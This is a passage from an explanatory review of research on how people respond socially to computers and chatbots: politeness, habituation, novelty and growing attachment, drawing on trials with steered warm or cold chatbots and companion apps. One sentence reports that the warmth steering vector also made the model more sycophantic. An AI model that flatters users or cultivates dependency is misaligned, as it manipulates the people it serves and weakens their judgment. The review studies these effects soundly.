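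The formula also leaves out factors that mattered in the experiments. In the desert task, the computer gave everyone identical information, but people warmed to it more when their evaluation depended on it. Reliance on a machine can evidently change the response even when the cues stay the same. Someone who starts using ChatGPT for a job search, and then for most other decisions, might similarly warm to it even if the model doesn't change. Nass and his colleagues did not test whether reliance built up over months has this effect.

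A chatbot's social cues can also change while its model stays fixed, because its replies depend on what the user writes. Suppose each session gets an intimacy score. The user's score is 1 plus half of the chatbot's score in the previous session, and the chatbot always matches the user's score. If the chatbot's score starts at 0, the user's scores are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Intimacy nearly doubles even though the user follows the same reciprocity rule throughout and the company never changes the model. The numbers are invented, but the rule is a simple version of the one in Moon's study.

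The politeness experiment could not have produced such a loop because everyone saw the same text in the same order. Griffin makes a related criticism of the whole programme. Reeves and Nass took their idea of interpersonal communication from social psychology, which Griffin says mostly studies how one person reacts to a stimulus. Communication scholars are more interested in the meanings two parties build together. This distinction mattered less when computers could only display prepared sentences.

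So the prediction that the social response stays level assumes that the cues and circumstances also stay the same. It is safest for small courtesies, such as thanking ChatGPT for a recipe, which don't depend on having done the same before.

### Whether friendship is one of the rules

Researchers can observe courtesy in a single session, but a bond needs some shared history. The desert experiment took about 50 minutes and measured rankings and ratings, so it could not show whether a student missed the computer the next day. Gambino and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat time as a variable and to follow people through repeated interactions.

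There is also some evidence that people hold back from forming relationships with machines. In an experiment that Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) describe in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, participants had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did far more to establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Participants' beliefs about what they were talking to did affect their behaviour here, but this need not contradict the politeness result. People may thank a machine without thinking but consider what it is before they try to befriend it.

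Defenders of CASA can reply that the machines of that time did not have rich enough cues. On this view, friendship has rules, as politeness does, and a machine with richer cues should trigger richer rules. Lombard and Xu turn this into testable propositions. Other things being equal, they expect people to respond more socially to technologies whose cues are more numerous and more human-like, and they think the quality of cues matters more than the number. They also hold that people can perceive companionship in a technology when several cues combine.

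This is a good reply, and it can explain the awkward pattern in the donated histories if each social rule has its own threshold. Plain text might be enough to trigger politeness, which would then have been at its ceiling when ChatGPT appeared. Friendship might need humour, apparent concern and some memory of earlier conversations, which only later models supplied. Better models would then increase companionship without changing politeness.

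Nobody has said in advance where the thresholds lie. Nass and Moon required "enough cues" without saying how many, and they conceded that their account "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Without fixed thresholds, researchers can always take a rise in companionship as proof that the cues had become sufficient, and no change as proof that they had not.

Chatbots only partly fit the more specific parts of Lombard and Xu's scheme. Lombard and Xu rank faces, gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and lifelike shapes highest, and they expect any one of these to be enough for people to perceive a social actor. They rank language lower because its effect depends so much on the wording. ChatGPT has none of the top-ranked cues when people type to it, yet most companion turns in the donated histories are typed. Lombard and Xu could answer that their scheme also treats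 responsiveness as enough by itself, and chatbots are responsive. They also cite an experiment in which cartoon characters made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, so more cues do not strengthen every response equally.

Friendship is also hard to reconcile with a constant level of social response, because its rules depend on how long people have known each other. Few people discuss their marriage with a stranger they have just met, even a charming one. If people apply the rules of friendship to chatbots, they should start reserved and open up over weeks, even with a model that never changes. Lombard and Xu allow for something like this when they write that people may need prolonged exposure to perceive a machine's personality and similar qualities. CASA is then compatible with the idea that closeness grows with use, because the social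 rules people apply to chatbots would themselves call for more openness over time.

Reeves and Nass mention one such rule in passing in their advice to software designers. They note that "Hello, how are you today?" can shrink to "Hi" as two people get to know each other. If the rule applies to chatbots, users who become closer to ChatGPT should become less formal with it, so their greetings should get shorter as their companion turns increase. The flat total for human-like language in the donated histories is too broad to confirm this. Counting greetings separately and following each user from their first month would show whether it happens.

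## Whether the social response survives familiarity

If people's social responses depend only on a machine's cues, those responses should not fade as people get used to computers. Nass and his colleagues recruited daily computer users, but in the early 1990s daily use mostly meant email and word processing. A computer that praised its own teaching was new even to these users. In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with students whose average age was 22.7.

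Of the 132 students, 74 rated the session on the computer that had taught them and 58 on an identical computer in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.7 in both groups. Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within them, was −0.03, compared with about 1.6 in 1994. Ratings given on the same computer had also varied less in 1994, but they did not in this study.

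Heyselaar concludes that CASA may apply only to emergent technology. People would respond socially to a kind of machine while it is new and stop once it is familiar, which could happen with chatbots and robots within a generation. On this view, the companion use in the donated ChatGPT histories is an early enthusiasm that will fade.

### One null result

Heyselaar chose a sample size that gave an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5. With groups of 74 and 58 people, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3. This excludes an effect as large as the one found in 1994, where even the low end of the estimate was about 0.6, but it doesn't exclude a small effect.

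Politeness to computers may not have declined between 1994 and 2022, because the effect may have been small all along. The original experiment and its two follow-ups had so few participants that they could easily have exaggerated it. The 1994 and 2022 experiments also took place in different countries and used different models of computer. To establish a decline, researchers would need several measurements over the years, all with decent samples.

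If students had stopped being polite, average ratings on the same computer should have dropped from 5.6 towards 4.5, the franker average given on the other computer in 1994. Instead they barely moved, to 5.7, and ratings on the other computer rose to 5.7 as well, as if students were now being polite on both. Comparing raw scores across 28 years and two countries is risky, and the Dutch students may have liked the lesson more. But they might also have been polite on both computers because, as Heyselaar mentions, people now tend to assume that all computers are connected. The students may have thought the first computer had access to what they typed on the second.

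An experiment with 72 people gives this idea some support. The researchers varied both the computer and the website on which people gave their ratings. Changing the computer made no significant difference, but changing the website did, with a *d* of about 0.5 (the interval ran from almost zero to almost 1). People who are used to the internet may be polite to the website rather than the computer. ChatGPT users can start a conversation on a phone and finish it on a laptop, and few would think they had switched partners. A fair modern version of the politeness test would have people rate ChatGPT either inside ChatGPT or on an unconnected form, using any computer.

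### Machines that were still new

The claim about emergent technology also depends on which machines count as new. Heyselaar notes that researchers found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. It is hard to see why a talking navigation system would count as new in 2005 if a text chatbot did not in 2003.

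Researchers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich tested the politeness effect with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in an experiment published in 2020. Each of 107 students chatted with Pepper for about a minute and a half on topics such as pets and favourite colours, while a hidden operator chose the robot's replies. Then Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet computer read out questions about how likeable Pepper was. Only five of the students had ever taken part in a robot experiment, so if novelty were enough to produce the effect, they should have rated Pepper more favourably when Pepper itself asked the questions.

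Students were not detectably kinder to Pepper when it asked for the ratings itself. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.05 when it asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The difference between the two robot conditions gives a *d* of 0.41, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.88, so a moderate effect remains possible. But students rated Pepper just as kindly on the tablet, where their answers should have been frankest.

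In a smartphone version of the experiment with 108 people, participants who rated a phone on that same phone were no kinder than those who answered on another laboratory phone, but they were kinder than those who answered on their own phones (*d* = 0.57). Gambino and colleagues list this among the studies that support CASA. The researchers had expected people to feel close enough to their own phones to be honest with them, as one might be with a friend. If that is right, familiarity changed which social rule people applied rather than stopping them from applying social rules.

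### When experience strengthens the response

Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, describe an earlier study of theirs in which only participants with more computer experience reacted to a flattering computer as people react to flattering people. These participants tended to believe the computer, felt better and rated its performance more highly. Most people would expect computer experts to be the least likely to treat a computer as a person.

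Novelty alone cannot explain why the response gets stronger with practice. Johnson and Gardner attribute this to mindlessness. People who have used computers for years can do so without paying much attention, so they are less likely than beginners, who have to concentrate, to reflect that the praise comes from a program. Lombard and Xu cite a study consistent with this explanation, in which analytical people were less susceptible to a computer's flattery than intuitive people.

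The 2007 experiment reused the desert survival task, in which being on the "blue team" with a computer had made no difference to people in the 1990s. Johnson and Gardner suspected that a team needs a rival team to have an effect. They assigned 60 students to work alone, in a red or blue team of people, or in a red or blue team that included the computers, which had cards and screen borders in the team's colour. Overall, these assignments had no significant effect. The researchers then divided the students by self-rated experience with computers. The 32 less experienced students still showed no effect. The 28 more experienced students enjoyed the tasks more when they belonged to any team, but when the computer was a teammate, they thought less of its information and moved their answers less towards its own.

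Johnson and Gardner had predicted that a computer teammate would have more influence, not less. They interpret the result as a black sheep effect, in which a group turns on a member who lets it down. People can treat a computer this way only if they have first accepted it as a member. But if both warmth and coldness towards a computer teammate count as social responses, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory. Johnson and Gardner also considered whether the students found a computer teammate absurd and rebelled. They rejected this explanation because only experienced students reacted, but those students might be the most likely to find the idea absurd.

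The numbers are also small, with twenty-eight students in three conditions, or about nine per condition. Johnson and Gardner analysed the experienced and inexperienced students separately, without testing whether the two groups differed from each other. General experience with computers is also different from long use of a particular one.

### Six weeks with one machine

Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011), in *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, followed the same people as they became familiar with a machine. For six weeks, 25 adults aged 55 to 68, almost all women, wore pedometers and could talk each day with an animated exercise counsellor on their home computers. At the end of each session, they were asked, either by the counsellor or in plain text, how many minutes they had walked the day before.

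People like to report good behaviour, so Pfeifer and Bickmore expected participants to log on more readily after a day with a lot of walking. They also expected this tendency to fade as the system grew familiar, and in the text group it did. In their statistical model, the coefficient linking steps to the odds of logging on fell from about 0.8 at the start to 0.3 after 40 days. In the character group, it rose from about 0.2 to 1.4. Familiarity seems to have had opposite effects in the two groups, even though their sessions differed only in how the system asked the last question.

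Logging on after a long walk is an indirect sign of a social response, and the experiment had only 12 or 13 people per group. The minutes people reported to the character also matched their pedometers better (a correlation of 0.75) than the minutes reported to the text (0.50), which fits poorly with the idea that people wanted to impress the character.

### Scripts for machines

Gambino and colleagues' idea that people learn separate scripts for machines could explain many of these results. They also consider a simpler explanation, that people notice they are dealing with a machine and deliberately treat it as one. People follow a learned script without deliberating. Someone who has owned a voice assistant for years says "timer, ten minutes" as automatically as they say "thank you" to a waiter.

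On this account, people begin with the script for dealing with other people, because it is the closest one they have, and adjust it where it fails. A new user may politely answer every question a chatbot asks, but after a few weeks ignore the questions and paste in a spreadsheet, having learned that this does no harm. Gambino and colleagues cite long-term studies in which responses changed in different directions over repeated interactions. In one study, children's social responses to robots declined, while in another, people came to trust a smartphone agent over two months.

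Hints of a separate script appeared in the 1990s. Johnson and Gardner describe an experiment by Morkes, Kernal and Nass in which people made as many jokes to a partner they believed was a computer as to one they believed was a person, but showed less mirth and made fewer sociable comments with the computer. This behavior could reflect a weaker version of the human script or the beginnings of a different one.

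A simple formula shows how experience could lower some social responses and raise others. Let *H* be how often someone does a certain thing under their script for people, *M* how often they do it under their script for machines, and *w* the share of occasions on which they follow the machine script. Then the observed rate is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wM*

As experience increases *w*, the rate moves from *H* towards *M*. For example, a hypothetical user thanks people for help 60% of the time but machines only 20% of the time. If *w* grows from 0.2 to 0.8, this user's thanks fall from 52% to 28%. Suppose the same user would mention an embarrassing worry in 5% of conversations with people but 15% of those with machines, because a machine won't repeat it to their friends. With the same change in *w*, these admissions rise from 7% to 13%.

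So long-term users could become less courteous to chatbots and confide in them more. Their habits should change fastest in the early months and then settle. These habits should also carry over to other chatbots, so someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude shouldn't go back to formal greetings, whereas a novelty effect should start again with the new chatbot. The donated histories are compatible with this, since they show an increase in companion turns but no increase in human-like language from users. However, Karnam and colleagues reported those trends by date rather than by how long each person had used chatbots, so the trends can't establish whether individual users changed as they gained experience.

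The theory's weakness is that *M* can take any value until somebody measures it. Gambino and colleagues accept that researchers first have to find out which scripts exist, and they recommend more open-ended methods, such as analysing people's own descriptions of an interaction. Researchers could then record how people with years of chatbot use behave and predict that newcomers will gradually adopt the same habits.

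### Scripts or cues

Lombard and Xu put more weight on the machine's cues than on the user's experience, which is only one of many individual differences in their scheme, along with age, personality and tolerance of imperfection. They also argue that treating a machine differently from a person does not by itself refute CASA, because people treat children, strangers and friends differently too.

Their scheme suggests that responses to weak cues may wear off sooner. They rank a robot's size as a weak cue partly because its effect on how close people let the robot come faded over three weeks of repeated trials. Pfeifer and Bickmore's results fit this, since the social effect grew with an animated character that spoke and shrank with text. Heyselaar's null result also fits, because the computer in that study displayed only impersonal text. The scheme doesn't explain why much the same text was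 apparently enough to produce a social response in 1994.

If people learn scripts for machines, someone who uses the same chatbot model for a year should start to behave differently towards it, even though its cues stay the same. If cues matter most, their behaviour should stay roughly the same until a warmer model arrives. But extra cues don't always have an effect. Pfeifer and Bickmore cite a web survey in which adding a photograph of the researcher did not make people give more socially acceptable answers to sensitive questions.

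### Tests with language models

Recent experiments suggest that social cues still influence people, but modestly. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a little over 220 people interacted with a language-model agent that was either complimentary or neutral. They rated social presence, the feeling of being with someone, at 4.10 with the complimentary agent and 3.56 with the neutral one. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth the size of the 1994 politeness effect, although the two experiments measured different things. People who felt more social presence also trusted the agent more.

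Flattery from a computer now gets a more mixed reaction than it did in Fogg and Nass's 1990s experiment. *When Flattery Backfires* describes an online experiment in which 167 people received product recommendations from a company's AI agent. When the agent flattered them, they found it warmer but less authentic. They may have learned to distrust praise from machines. But many shoppers also distrust flattery from a human sales assistant, so it is equally plausible that the participants reacted to the agent as they would to a person.

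*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), from Tilburg University, closely repeats a 2019 chatbot experiment, allowing a rare comparison over time. Both experiments tested a "conversational human voice", a personal and informal style of writing. In the newer one, this style again increased social presence and, through it, people's liking for the brand. It had no significant overall effect on how warm the chatbot seemed, and the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. Familiarity could be the reason, but the 2019 effects may also have been overestimates, as first results often are. People who have used ChatGPT may also find an informal style unremarkable because they now expect it from chatbots.

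The experiment closest to companionship is *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026). Its 52 participants, at a university in Singapore, chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on each of five evenings and wrote a journal on another five. Half began with the chats. Participants rated the technology as more empathetic and lifelike after the week of chatting than after the week of writing, but no more human-like. The researchers suggest that users may regard a chatbot as a separate kind of living entity. Users who see it that way would have good reason to develop a separate script for interacting with it.

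The participants followed instructions to treat ChatGPT as a friend and used a standard prompt to make it friendly, so the experiment can't show whether they would have treated it that way without being told to. They also answered no questions before the first week, so the results compare two activities but do not show how much anyone's view of ChatGPT changed.

None of these experiments repeats the 1994 comparison using a chatbot. They vary the machine's behaviour and ask people what they think of it, whereas the politeness experiment kept the machine's behaviour the same and looked for courtesy that people denied showing. Courtesy in chat logs can't simply replace that experiment, because users now have a practical reason to be polite. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites earlier research which found that language models perform worse when prompts are impolite. A user who types "please"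 to get a better answer is not following a social rule. Thanks after the last answer are better evidence of a social response, because the user has no further answer to improve.

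## Novelty and habituation: what fades with repeated use

People who stop thanking a chatbot may have learned a separate script for machines, or they may just have got used to it. Novelty and habituation are the simplest explanations of how a response changes with use. Both predict that it will shrink, but habituation doesn't require initial excitement. Heyselaar gives robot tutors as an example of a novelty effect. Children first learned more from them than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks.

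The usual curve for habituation is exponential, which means that each exposure removes the same fraction of whatever can still fade. Let *y*₀ be the response at the start, *y*∞ the level that remains once the thing is familiar, and *r* the fraction of the excess that survives each exposure. After *n* exposures the response is

*y*ₙ = *y*∞ + (*y*₀ − *y*∞)*r*ⁿ

For example, someone might at first give 15% of their turns to companionship and eventually settle at 5%. If the excess over 5% halves each month, the share falls from 15% to 10%, then 7.5%, 6.25% and so on.

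A novelty effect can follow the same curve, with *n* counting weeks since first use instead of exposures, but the two effects differ when people take a break. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists recovery after a pause and a faster decline when exposures come close together among the standard properties of habituation. So if users are habituating, daily users should lose interest sooner than weekly users, and someone who returns from a two-week holiday should chat more than they did just before it. A novelty effect shouldn't recover after a holiday, because the chatbot is no longer new.

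If the model doesn't change, neither novelty nor habituation alone can produce a sustained rise like the one in the donated ChatGPT histories, unless users become less embarrassed with repeated use.

### New features and new users

However, ChatGPT kept changing while companion use rose, and habituation is specific to the repeated stimulus. According to *Habituation as optimal filtering*, a new stimulus gets a stronger response than the familiar one and can revive the response to the familiar one. For example, the ChatGPT donors rarely used voice, but trying it once or twice might have renewed their interest in typed chat.

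A stream of new features can therefore keep interest up, but keeping it rising is harder. If every release adds one unit of interest and four-fifths of existing interest fades between releases, the successive peaks are 1, 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, which are close to the ceiling of 1.25 by the third release. Further growth requires more exciting or more frequent releases, or excitement that fades slowly. Interest may not even stay at that ceiling, because habituation research shows that a stimulus that revives an old response loses this effect when repeated, so a chatbot's tenth new voice probably excites people less than its first.

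New users could have a similar effect, because each of them starts at the top of the curve. If newcomers gave 15% of their turns to companionship and experienced users gave 5%, the proportion of newcomers would have to rise from 7% to 41% for the average to rise from 5.7% to 9.1%. That could happen to a service that suddenly becomes popular, but among the donors the proportion of newcomers was more likely falling between May 2024 and mid-2025. Their histories averaged 714 days when Karnam and colleagues collected them, so the average donor started between the summer of 2023 and early 2024.

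### From friend to thing

Before large language models, people tired of chatbots quickly. Mitsuku was among the best of that generation and had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, four times. In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people chat with it seven times over three weeks, for five minutes each time. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people's attraction to Mitsuku and their self-disclosure fell over time, and at the end they did not regard it as a friend.

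In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), a Tilburg University news article, the two researchers explain that participants were impressed with Mitsuku at first, but then noticed that it repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats and sometimes replied incomprehensibly. Participants also missed humour and empathy. The researchers thought Mitsuku's repeated mentions of being a robot also got in the way of friendship. Researchers often cite this as a novelty effect, but the participants' complaints were more specific.

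Someone who hears the same joke for the third time learns that the chatbot doesn't have many jokes, and is disappointed. Habituation would set in with any chatbot that stayed the same, however good, whereas disappointment depends on the chatbot's faults, and newer models such as ChatGPT have fewer of these particular faults. The Mitsuku results are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot that remembers them and rarely repeats itself.

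Voice assistants showed a similar decline in people's homes. In *Once a kind friend is now a thing*, Cho, Lee and Lee (2019) followed eight households for 12 weeks after each got its first Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests. They used diaries, surveys and interviews to trace how the device lost its presence in the home. They found that its voice, physical form and fixed place in the house all shaped what people expected of it. A sample of eight households is enough to describe how such a decline happens, but too small to show how common it is.

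A larger study, *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior* (2023), found no general decline. Researchers at the University of Würzburg gave students an Alexa or Google speaker for nine months and analysed roughly the first four. Hardly any students called the speaker a friend when asked directly (the average was 1.2 on a seven-point scale). They also answered a questionnaire about qualities of friendship, such as trust and attachment, and the researchers used the answers to sort them into two groups. Scores in the "friend" group rose from 2.3 to 2.8 out of 6, while scores in the other group stayed at about 1.6.

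Part of that divergence comes from the method. The researchers sorted students by their scores at the later date, so students whose scores had happened to rise were more likely to land in the "friend" group. The average over both groups doesn't have this problem. It rose from about 2.0 to 2.2, a small change that left it well below the middle of the scale, but habituation predicts a fall.

The speakers' logs also recorded the number of words per command, which stayed at 3.9 in the "friend" group between the first and last month but fell from 3.3 to 2.9 in the other group. Commands can get shorter because interest fades, but also because people use fewer words once they know what a machine needs. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants used a companion agent for 14 days, and the length of their messages per turn fell by 4.3% a day, or over 40%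 in total. Yet they opened the agent as often as before and rated its help more highly in the second week than in the first. Message length may therefore be a poor measure of habituation in chat logs.

### A month with a model that stayed the same

The best evidence on what fades comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the population by age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

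The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that Kirk and colleagues made warmer or colder with a steering vector. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list, which is added to the model's own to shift every reply toward a chosen behavior. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Multiplying the vector by a strength, *λ*, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the chatbot. The warm versions (*λ* above 0) joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. The cold versions were formal and impersonal.

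Users could not easily undo the treatment. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through, such as talking like close friends, the steered model hardly changed, while models that had only been instructed how to behave changed a lot. A participant therefore had the same chatbot in the fourth week as in the first. The novelty and habituation curves assume a chatbot that stays the same, which ChatGPT's users never had.

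Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and half to talk about UK policy. Separately, they gave a random half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session, so people who got bored and left can't have distorted the results much. Chatbots weren't new to everyone, since a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year.

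After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on a scale from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging). The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth.

Only about half of this change fits Kirk and colleagues' description of it as habituation to warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the warm versions' lost advantage therefore came from higher ratings of the cold versions, and habituation doesn't make anything more engaging. There was also no general novelty effect of chatting with an AI every day, which should have lowered the ratings of all five versions.

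Stronger stimuli normally cause less habituation, but in this trial the ratings also fell more for the warmer versions. People may instead be judging a chatbot against what they are used to, which would explain both trends. In the first session they would compare it with ChatGPT or with whatever they expected, so a warm one would seem unusually lively and a cold one unusually dull. After three weeks their own chatbot would have become the standard, so it would no longer seem unusual. If this is right, people notice when a chatbot becomes warmer more than they notice how warm it is.

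Emotional conversations lost their appeal in much the same way. They were 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates in the first session, but the difference shrank by 0.22 points per session, so by the end of the month the debates were probably slightly more engaging. People also found emotional conversations less helpful over the weeks. Warmth had no effect on helpfulness at any stage.

Not every response declined.

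| Response (0–100 scales) | Average gap between warm and cold versions | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (no detectable difference) | Stable |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell with all versions, slightly faster with warm ones |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | 6.0 | Rose with all versions, slightly faster with warm ones |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No detectable trend |

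### Attachment

Kirk and colleagues relate these results to a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year but crave them as much as ever. To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each Friday whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This sadness, which they call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and a little faster with the warm versions.

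Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness at a final goodbye differs from a craving that grows with use. People also get sad at the end of a holiday or an evening class, and 93% of the participants said they had enjoyed the study. The gap between warm and cold versions is better evidence, because everyone faced the same ending and people with a warm chatbot were sadder about it. But that gap grew by only about 3 points over the month, and the growth was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

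Reliance and disclosure grew more clearly, though this depended on the topic. Kirk and colleagues defined reliance as acting on the chatbot's advice or wishing to consult it between sessions. People who had emotional conversations scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 points to 9. Over the same month, the emotional group found their conversations less engaging relative to the policy group, so enjoyment and willingness to confide can evidently move in opposite directions.

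Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether they came to like and want the chatbot more or less. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a signal of dependency. Warm versions led to one extra case for every 23 people. However, the pattern was less common than it would be by chance. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so 28% would show both if the two were unrelated. Liking and wanting moved together in most people, both rising for 45% and both falling for 18%.

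The warm chatbots did not reduce loneliness or depression more than the cold ones did. They made people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, but a single session had no such effect a month later.

### Framing

Participants placed their chatbot on a line from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", the trial's closest measure of whether they saw it as a companion. Most placed it nearer the tool end, but those with a warm version placed it 14.5 points closer to the friend end than those with a cold one, among the largest effects in the trial. Emotional conversations moved ratings 5.7 points toward the friend end, and memory moved them 3.0 points.

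This difference showed no detectable trend across the four weekly measurements, whereas people's enjoyment declined and their willingness to confide grew. Kirk and colleagues first asked the question at the end of the first week, after five conversations, so people must have formed their view within days, possibly in the first chat.

The CASA paradigm predicts a constant level when the cues are constant. The trial is the clearest support for that prediction so far, although its question asked for a considered opinion and CASA is about behaviour that people don't think about. If ChatGPT's users are similar, a warmer model would change how they see it within about a week, and the change would last. A rise that continues for a year would then require a series of warmer models, and Kirk and colleagues found an upward trend in relationship-seeking across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025.

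The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, at least at the extreme settings that the researchers tested beforehand, so flattery may explain some of the effect attributed to warmth. The study also lasted only four weeks, and a view that holds steady for a month could still change over a year, especially among people who turn to a chatbot during a crisis.

### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took longer and the pay was the same either way, but 44% of participants did it.

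On its own, this figure could simply reflect the kind of courtesy that Nass studied. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared it with a second study, in which 1,506 other people had a single session with the chatbot and then got the same choice. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session. If the response were purely automatic and depended only on the chatbot's cues, the two rates should have been about equal.

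A sizeable minority seem to say goodbye out of habit, and a month of contact seems to lead others to do so. Those who said goodbye after a month were much sadder that the conversations were over (65.6 points, against 35.9 among those who didn't). Warmth made a difference only after a month. Goodbyes were then most common with moderately warm versions but also fairly common with the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ on average. Many of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version were probably just being polite. They are unlikely to have grown fond of it, and nearly 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards.

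The comparison between one session and a month is weaker than the rest of the trial because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. Both groups came from the same pool, but someone who completes 20 sessions may be more conscientious, or fonder of chatbots, than someone who signs up for one. The single session also took 30 to 40 minutes, including questionnaires, so people may have been keen to leave. Even a perfect comparison would not refute CASA entirely, because people also take more trouble saying goodbye to a colleague they have known for a month than to a cashier.

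A month of chatting with warm versions also made participants more inclined, by 4.9 points, to think that AI really is conscious, although most still thought that it isn't. A single session had no detectable effect. Nass and Moon explained social responses without appealing to any such belief. Their explanation may still be right for a first encounter, but it is less clearly right for regular users if regular use changes what they believe.

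### Who carries on

People can say in a questionnaire that they want a chatbot without going on to use one. Guingrich and Graziano tested whether people keep using one when nobody pays them to. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the end, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 22% had carried on for at least a few days, compared with 62% in the word-game group. Six of the 65 (9%) were still using Replika, and 26 (40%) were still playing the games.

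For people who had not gone looking for a companion, three weeks of daily chat rarely created a habit. One result resembled a novelty effect, with the Replika group feeling more need for company and support than the Wordle group after one week and after two, but not after three. Wordle is a demanding comparison, though, because some participants may have played it before the study, and it supplies a new puzzle every day, while a chatbot depends on its user to think of something to talk about.

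These results don't necessarily contradict the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and people could find a warm chatbot more tempting than a cold one but less tempting than Wordle. It also measured intentions, which people may not act on. If most people drop a companion app within weeks and a few keep using it, the average person habituates, but logs of long-term users include only the exceptions.

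In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the increase in companionship disappears if people who stopped using chatbots are counted as having no companion at the end. *Living with AI Companions* reports that 331 people were still using chatbots at the follow-up, of whom 173 (52%) had described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship at the start and 217 (66%) did a year later. Another 108 people had stopped. People whose main use was companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else, so roughly 52% of those who stopped had presumably been companion users too. When they are included, the share among all 439 people goes from about 52% to 49%.

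Some people leave because they no longer need a companion, not because of boredom or habituation. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study, one person used a therapeutic chat daily for six months to analyse social interactions, then found they could manage without it. Another had gone from intense involvement to occasional visits, and compared their companions to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Others had started casually and grown more attached. Average use across such people can stay flat even when nearly everyone's use is changing.

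In these studies, it is mainly enjoyment that fades. Users' view of the chatbot as a friend held steady for a month, and their attachment held steady or grew. The consequences depend on the product. Replika users who stop enjoying it have little reason to open it and soon drop out of the data. People who tire of chatting with ChatGPT will still return to it for practical tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet. They still think of it as they did before, and may confide in it when they are upset about something like a divorce.

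## Closeness that grows with repeated use

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people enjoyed a warm chatbot less as the weeks passed but were sadder to lose it. The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973 that people become close by telling each other about themselves, a little at a time. Their idea, called social penetration theory, offers a reason why attachment might grow with use.

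The theory separates the breadth of what people disclose from its depth. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that breadth covers the range of topics and the time and detail people give to each, while depth is how personal the information feels. Two colleagues who chat about films, football and holidays disclose with some breadth, and they add some depth if one of them admits that he dreads going home.

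Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they slept badly, and it replies sympathetically and asks whether something is worrying them. Encouraged, they mention trouble at work the next day, and a week later they say that they have been drinking and are afraid of losing their job. Each good response makes the next disclosure feel less risky. It also makes the person feel closer to the chatbot, and people tell more to those they feel close to. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes disclosure and closeness as reinforcing each other.

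A simple version of this is the habituation curve turned upside down. Let *c*₀ be closeness at the start, *K* the most that this person would ever feel towards this chatbot, and *g* the fraction of the remaining distance that each conversation covers. After *n* conversations, closeness is

*c*ₙ = *K* − (*K* − *c*₀)(1 − *g*)ⁿ

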